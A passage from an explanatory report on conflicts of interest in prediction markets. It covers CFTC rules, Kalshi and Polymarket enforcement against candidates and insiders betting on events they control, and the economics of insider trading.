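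Good Judgment, the company that runs the public site Good Judgment Open, also produces forecasts for paying clients, who may have their own view of the answer. One client asked its forecasters whether Covid-19 had a natural origin. *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* recounts that the client questioned the forecasters partway through and asked them to respond to several studies. Their probability of a natural origin fell from 73% to 67% over the following days, then ended at 74%. The blog post suggests that clients could bias results by questioning forecasters like this, though new evidence is also a good reason to change a forecast. The origin may never be established, in which case the forecasts can't be scored to check whether the client's questions helped.

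### What each safeguard leaves open

| Safeguard | Conflict it reduces | Conflict it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Separate resolvers | Authors ruling on their own bets | Bettors who can change the event, and resolvers with interests of their own |
| Disclosure | Hidden stakes | Stakes that everyone can see, and second accounts |
| Recusal from betting | Authors profiting from the event or the ruling | Pride, and bets by friends |
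| Outside review | Plainly false rulings | Biased rulings that are still defensible |
| Annulment | Arbitrary rulings on unclear questions | Bettors who gain from having a question cancelled |
| Reputation | Repeated cheating under one name | A single large fraud, and answers nobody can check |

None of these sites appears to have tested its rules by applying them to some questions and not to others. Grugett says that letting users judge their own markets "largely works", but a founder's impression is weak evidence, particularly about undetected cheating.

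Accuracy scores don't settle the question either, because Metaculus could score better than Manifold even if every Manifold author were honest. When a critic cited Brier scores of 0.111 for Metaculus and 0.168 for Manifold, Grugett accepted that Metaculus performs better but pointed out that Manifold covers far more subjects, including personal questions that are harder to forecast. Metaculus also turns away many questions that would be hard to resolve.

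There is little evidence on cancellations. One user roughly estimates that about 1 in 20 large Manifold markets have problems with their criteria, and many of those are cancelled. Metaculus annulled 3 of the 50 questions in one competition. These figures are too rough to rank the two sites, but they suggest that professional review doesn't eliminate unclear questions.

In the Manifold data, prices in self-markets were even more overoptimistic when the author never traded. This is some evidence against recusal, but it doesn't prove that recusal makes prices worse, because authors who choose not to bet may differ from other authors. A site that required recusal would need to persuade authors to share what they know in another way, such as posting progress reports.

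## Rules and enforcement on real-money exchanges

Kalshi resolves its own markets, so traders there cannot decide the outcome of their own bets, as market authors on Manifold can. They can still bet real money on events they control. US law addresses this by restricting what exchanges may list and by punishing some traders afterwards. The exchanges add their own bans, some stricter than the law.

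### What the law asks of exchanges and traders

An exchange that offers event contracts to the US public must register with the CFTC and list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". According to the CFTC, the exchange itself certifies that its contracts comply with the law, and the regulator may review them afterwards. Older exchanges complained that prediction markets were taking advantage of this process. In March 2026, the CFTC asked exchanges to consult it before opening markets that might be vulnerable to manipulation or insider trading, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFTC Offers First Guidance on Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026).

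The main federal rule for traders is the CFTC's Rule 180.1, which forbids fraud and deception. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rule is less restrictive than the law on shares. Traders don't have to reveal what they know, and betting on private information is generally illegal only if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source.

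That condition fits a soldier who bets on a secret raid, but not a candidate who privately decides to quit a race and bets on it, because the candidate didn't take the information from anyone. Levin and colleagues therefore distinguish the misuse of confidential information from what they call structural risk, which arises when traders can influence the event. Traders can be legally liable for using that influence to win a bet or for making misleading statements that move the price, but simply placing the bet may break only the exchange's rules.

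In February 2026, the CFTC's enforcement staff issued an advisory setting out their powers over fraud and manipulation in these markets, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). It is still fairly unclear how far those powers extend when a trader owns the confidential information and controls the event.

### The state of the rules in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the CFTC approved the final version of the rule it had proposed in June (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication (Gayed, *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, 2026). A 2024 proposal, which the CFTC withdrew in February 2026, would have banned every contract involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity. The CFTC will now decide whether such contracts are against the public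 interest.

A contract "involves" one of these activities only if an event within the activity determines how the contract settles. In the June proposal's football example, a bet on how many touchdowns a player will score involves gaming, but a bet on attendance does not, because ticket buyers determine attendance.

Several of the factors that the CFTC proposed in June concern conflicts of interest. The CFTC would view a contract less favourably if only one person or a small group had real insight into the event, and more favourably if the exchange barred likely insiders, checked customers' identities and monitored trading. No single factor would be decisive. The law firm Manatt's *CFTC Defines the Rules of the Road for Prediction Markets* contrasts a bet on who will win the World Cup with one on whether a star striker will get injured. The CFTC considers the second kind easier to manipulate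 because it depends on a narrow event that someone can control.

However, this review leaves out many of the questions that one person can decide, because the June proposal excluded elections, legislative votes, appointments and other political occurrences. A market on whether a politician will attend a speech would therefore probably be subject only to the general requirement about manipulation, which the exchange applies to itself.

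Another new rule should help investigators by requiring exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). On 3 December, the CFTC also proposed restrictions on advertising, undisclosed promotion by influencers and betting with credit cards. These would protect customers from sales tactics more than from traders who control the event.

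Who should regulate these markets is still in dispute. Several states argue that the exchanges are breaking state gambling laws, and the CFTC is fighting those states in court. In October 2026 the CFTC proposed adding event contracts to the definition of swaps, a class of financial contract over which it has exclusive authority (Tupikova 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*).

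Members of Congress have proposed bills to restrict prediction markets. According to Venable's *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026), Kalshi and Polymarket appeared to be changing their rules partly because they expected new legislation. The House Oversight Committee has also been investigating how well the two exchanges enforce their bans on insider trading, and both companies briefed it privately in June.

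### Who may not trade

Kalshi bans bets of any size by decision makers, its term for people with "direct influence on the outcome of the underlying event". Candidates are decision makers in markets on their own races. The Washington Examiner's *Kalshi cracks down on candidates abusing platform as Pritzker targets insider trading* quotes a Kalshi statement explaining that candidates can influence a market by staying in a race or leaving it.

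WHYY's *Campaign staffers keep trying to bet on races* reports that Kalshi also bars everyone who works on a campaign from betting on elections, whether or not they have inside information. This rule is much easier to enforce than a ban on using inside information, because Kalshi only has to establish where someone works, not what they knew when they placed the bet. It may seem harsh on junior employees who know nothing useful.

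To find customers who may have a conflict of interest, Kalshi compares their names with the Federal Election Commission's lists of paid campaign staff. It also searches social media and employment records for links between suspicious bettors and events, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). In June 2026, Kalshi made traders in sensitive markets verify their employment (Traders Union's *CFTC proposes rule framework for prediction markets*).

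Polymarket runs two exchanges. The CFTC regulates the US one, which requires customers to identify themselves. The international one is larger and essentially unregulated, and people can trade on it anonymously with cryptocurrency, according to NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026). UMA's token holders settle disputes only on the international exchange. On both exchanges, Polymarket forbids people from trading on information they have a duty to protect.

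Shana Bautista, a former FBI official who joined Polymarket in June 2026, leads a team of 16 that investigates trading on both exchanges. Its software combines data from social media, the FEC, banks and cryptocurrency companies, and alerts the team when a user shows enough warning signs. Bautista said, for example, that four or five new accounts placing trades in quick succession from the same device would suggest an attempt to distort an election price.

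Bautista told NPR that the team had never worked on a case in which it could not "potentially" identify the people involved. That record does not cover traders who leave no warning signs, since they never become cases, and a potential identification may not be enough to prove who placed a bet.

### Candidates who bet on themselves

In April 2026, Kalshi suspended three congressional candidates for betting on their own races (ABC News, *Prediction market Kalshi suspends 3 congressional candidates*, 2026). In August, it penalised three more candidates and banned former congressman George Santos for life (ABC News, *Prediction market Kalshi announces lifetime ban against former Rep. George Santos*, 2026).

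| Person | Subject of the bets | Financial penalty | Suspension from Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Klein | Own race | $539.85 | 5 years |
| Ezekiel Enriquez | Own race | $784.20 | 5 years |
| Mark Moran | Whether Moran would run, then own race | $6,229.30 plus any profits | 5 years |
| Ben Midgley | Own race, under $1,000 | A few thousand dollars | 3 years |
| Laurie Buckhout | Own race, under $1,000 | A few thousand dollars | 3 years |
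| Stephen Cloobeck | Own candidacy, about $10,000 | $31,770 | 3 years |
| George Santos | Own attendance at a speech | $17,500 plus winnings, imposed by the CFTC | Life |

Moran's first bet is the clearest example of a bettor controlling the outcome. The market was about who would run for public office that year, and Moran bet on Moran's own candidacy before announcing a campaign for the US Senate. Moran later claimed to have placed the bet "because I wanted to get caught", to see whether and how Kalshi would act. Enriquez and Klein settled with Kalshi and admitted breaking its rules. Moran refused to settle and received a larger penalty.

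Candidates have much more control over losing an election than over winning it. A bet on victory gives them another reason to campaign, which is harmless in much the same way as a student's bet on finishing a thesis, but a bet on defeat pays them to quit. The August cases show that people with influence over an event were betting on it, though Kalshi did not reveal the exact nature of the bets, and ABC News reports no accusation that any of the six candidates threw a race.

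Before the 2026 State of the Union address, the US president's annual speech to Congress, Santos made public statements about his plans to attend and then bet on whether he would, an outcome he controlled. Kalshi concluded that he had intended the statements to move the price before he bought, and that they did. Santos settled with the CFTC and later responded to the ban with a post on X mocking Kalshi.

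This trick can make money even if the person never changes their plans. Suppose the thesis market stands at 0.70 and the student, who fully intends to finish, tells everyone that the thesis is hopeless. The price falls to 0.20. The student buys YES, finishes on time and makes 0.80 per share instead of 0.30. Checking the resolution or the outcome would reveal nothing wrong, because the market resolved correctly and the student did what they had always planned, so the only evidence is that the student made a false statement and then bought shares.

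Santos appears to be the clearest example so far of a federal penalty for betting on an event the bettor controlled. Two better-known prosecutions concern inside information, and neither depends on the accused having influenced the outcome. The CFTC's complaint against Gannon Van Dyke, the soldier accused of betting on the operation against Maduro, was its first for insider trading in event contracts, according to the law firm Lowenstein. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty to the related criminal charges. In May 2026, prosecutors charged a Google employee with fraudulently making more than $1 million on Polymarket by using inside information about what people were searching for.

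### The dispute over insiders and accuracy

In its June proposal, the CFTC defends prediction markets as a way to combine what many people know, since traders lose money if they are wrong. This argument could easily be extended to support letting insiders trade, because their trades move the price toward the truth.

Critics reply that insiders profit at the expense of other traders, who may stop trading. Suppose a dealer quotes prices for an event with a 50% chance, and 10% of the people who trade already know the outcome. The dealer loses to them every time, so to break even it has to sell YES shares at 0.55 and buy them at 0.45. Ordinary traders then lose an average of 0.05 on each share. If 40% of traders know the outcome, the dealer's prices move to 0.70 and 0.30, and ordinary traders lose 0.20. Some of them leave, which increases the proportion of insiders and widens the gap between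 the dealer's prices further. Eventually insiders may have nobody to trade with, and the price never reflects what they know.

Both sides can be right in this example. While ordinary traders remain, observers learn something from each purchase, and the best estimate after a purchase rises from 0.50 to 0.55 in the first case and to 0.70 in the second. So a few insiders make the price more accurate, but too many may destroy the market. Ordinary traders have not all left, since Gayed reports that about 1.55 million accounts traded roughly $6 billion in sports contracts in December 2025. But many of these customers may not know how often they bet against someone better informed.

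The defence of insider trading is much weaker when the insiders can change the result. In *Big Players ravage prediction markets*, Hanke and Koppl (2026) accept that prices can track the truth about the weather, which no trader can influence. They doubt that prices can do the same for interest rates, for example, if members of the committee that sets US rates can bet on them. Other traders would then do better to study the committee members than the economy.

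A person who merely knows the answer is stuck with it, but a person who decides the answer can change it after others have followed their bets. Suppose an official plans to approve a project and buys 1,000 YES shares at 0.50. Traders notice, treat the purchase as inside information and push the price to 0.90. If the official goes ahead as planned, the shares make a profit of 500. But the official can instead sell them for a profit of 400, buy 1,000 NO shares at 0.10 and reject the project, which earns another 900. An ordinary insider can't do this because the NO shares would be worthless. The more other traders trust the official's bets as a source of information, the more the official can gain by reversing the decision. (The example ignores the effect of the official's own orders on the price, which would reduce both profits.)

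People with influence may also bet to mislead. The CFTC gives the example of attackers who buy NO in a market on whether an attack will happen at a particular place. They expect to lose money, but the low YES price could draw attention away from the target. The economist Rajiv Sethi told NPR that a belief that a candidate is losing momentum can itself affect an election's result, which gives a campaign another motive to move the price.

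The theoretical argument against letting decision makers bet is strong, but there is little evidence of how often officials bet on their own decisions. Hanke and Koppl's main example is from 2021, when two Federal Reserve officials turned out to have traded extensively in the financial markets while the central bank was spending trillions of dollars to support those markets. They also quote the European Securities and Markets Authority, which wrote in September 2026 that prediction markets are "rife with insider trading". That statement is about traders with inside information, and it doesn't establish how many of them could influence the event.

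### Bans, limits and refusals to list

A ban on trading by decision makers stops them from profiting by changing an event only if the exchange can identify them. Checking traders against FEC lists, as Kalshi does, is cheap and catches people who use their own names. But those lists cover federal campaigns, and two of the candidates penalised in August, Cloobeck and Midgley, were running for governor. Lists of paid staff also omit volunteers and relatives. One campaign employee told NPR that they had got around Kalshi's block, and shared records of recent trades.

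On Polymarket's international exchange, anonymous accounts make a ban even harder to enforce. The public record of trades can help investigators later, but an investigation doesn't correct a price that people have already relied on.

Penalties would have to be large to make up for weak detection. Suppose a candidate spends $10,000 on shares at $0.25 each that pay $1 if the candidate quits the race, then quits and makes a $30,000 profit. If the exchange took back the profit and imposed a $31,770 penalty, as in Cloobeck's case, whenever it caught someone doing this, the scheme would still make money on average unless the chance of getting caught was above about 49%. For most politicians, losing the race and the public embarrassment would probably matter more than the money, but an unknown employee who can delay an announcement by a day has less to lose.

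Limits on the size of bets reduce the profit from influencing an outcome, and the exchange doesn't need to know who has influence to apply them. With a limit of 1,000 shares that pay $1 each, a candidate could never make more than $1,000 by quitting, which is too little to justify abandoning a campaign. The same limit is a much weaker deterrent in a market on whether somebody will attend a speech, because that person gives up almost nothing by staying home. To enforce limits, exchanges also have to check identities, because one person can open several accounts.

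An exchange or the CFTC can avoid the problem by refusing to allow a market, but then nobody gets the forecast. The CFTC also worries that refusing would push traders to foreign exchanges with less supervision, and it counts this as a reason to allow a contract. The worry is realistic, since the alleged bets on Maduro were on an exchange that had not registered with the CFTC, but it is a less convincing reason to allow a market whose forecast has little value.

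The CFTC's own reasoning suggests that refusing to list a market gives up little when the only people with real insight are insiders, such as military officers or referees. If the law forbids them to trade, the price will mostly reflect guesses by people who know very little. Letting them trade would make the price more informative but reward them for leaking secrets or changing the event. Elections are different because thousands of outsiders can study polls and local conditions, so the price can remain informative without bets from candidates and their staff. For elections, banning insiders from trading seems better than refusing to list the market, even if some people evade the ban.

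The exchanges that choose among these measures also have a conflict of interest, because they profit from trading in popular markets even if those markets are easy to manipulate. But a reputation for rigged markets could drive customers away, which gives exchanges a reason to police them. NPR reports that the CFTC has largely left this policing to the companies. Hanke and Koppl point out that Donald Trump Jr.'s investment firm bought shares in Polymarket, which received a federal licence to operate in the US in 2025, during his father's presidency. The timing doesn't show that one led to the other, but it makes the regulator's independence less certain.

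### What the enforcement figures leave out

Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and said it had passed that number in the first quarter of 2026, so the rate had at least quadrupled. More people may have been cheating, but Kalshi's growth, its improving surveillance and betting on an approaching election would also raise the number of investigations. An investigation does not necessarily find a violation, and ABC News does not say how many ended in a penalty.

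Kalshi's counts of blocked traders are also hard to interpret. In May, its head of enforcement, Robert DeNault, told ABC News that comparing names had prevented hundreds of cases of insider trading. In July, the company said it had blocked dozens of campaign staff from election markets, according to NPR. These statements may describe different groups or count repeated attempts differently. Kalshi also blocks staff whether or not they know anything useful, so a blocked bet is not necessarily a case of insider trading.

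A week before the November 2026 midterm elections, Polymarket said it had investigated dozens of bets related to them. A person familiar with the investigations told NPR that the company had referred at least two to the CFTC. Bautista's team of 16 was receiving hundreds of alerts a day, so most alerts evidently did not lead to investigations of election bets. Many may have been false alarms or about other markets, but the team may also have been too small to follow up on every alert that deserved attention.

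The people who got caught are unlikely to be typical of those who break the rules. Most of the candidates made small bets, and one claimed to have wanted to be caught. People who bet through a friend or spread a large bet over several accounts are harder to find and probably have more money at stake. The published cases are therefore a poor guide to the total number of violations, and may make the average violation seem less serious than it is.

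An exchange could estimate how many violators it misses by checking how much two detection methods overlap. Suppose comparing names finds 40 campaign employees who placed forbidden bets, and tips from the public find 30, including 12 of the same people. Tips therefore found 30% of the people identified by name. If the two methods are independent, tips probably found about 30% of all violators too, which suggests a total of about 100. The exchange would have identified 58 of them and missed about 42. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate would be too low if both methods tend to miss the same people, such as those who bet through a discreet friend.

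An exchange could also recruit campaign staff to try to place forbidden bets and publish how many succeeded. This would measure how well the ban stops people who try to get around it, which a count of penalties cannot do. The campaign employee NPR reported on provides a single, unplanned test of this kind.
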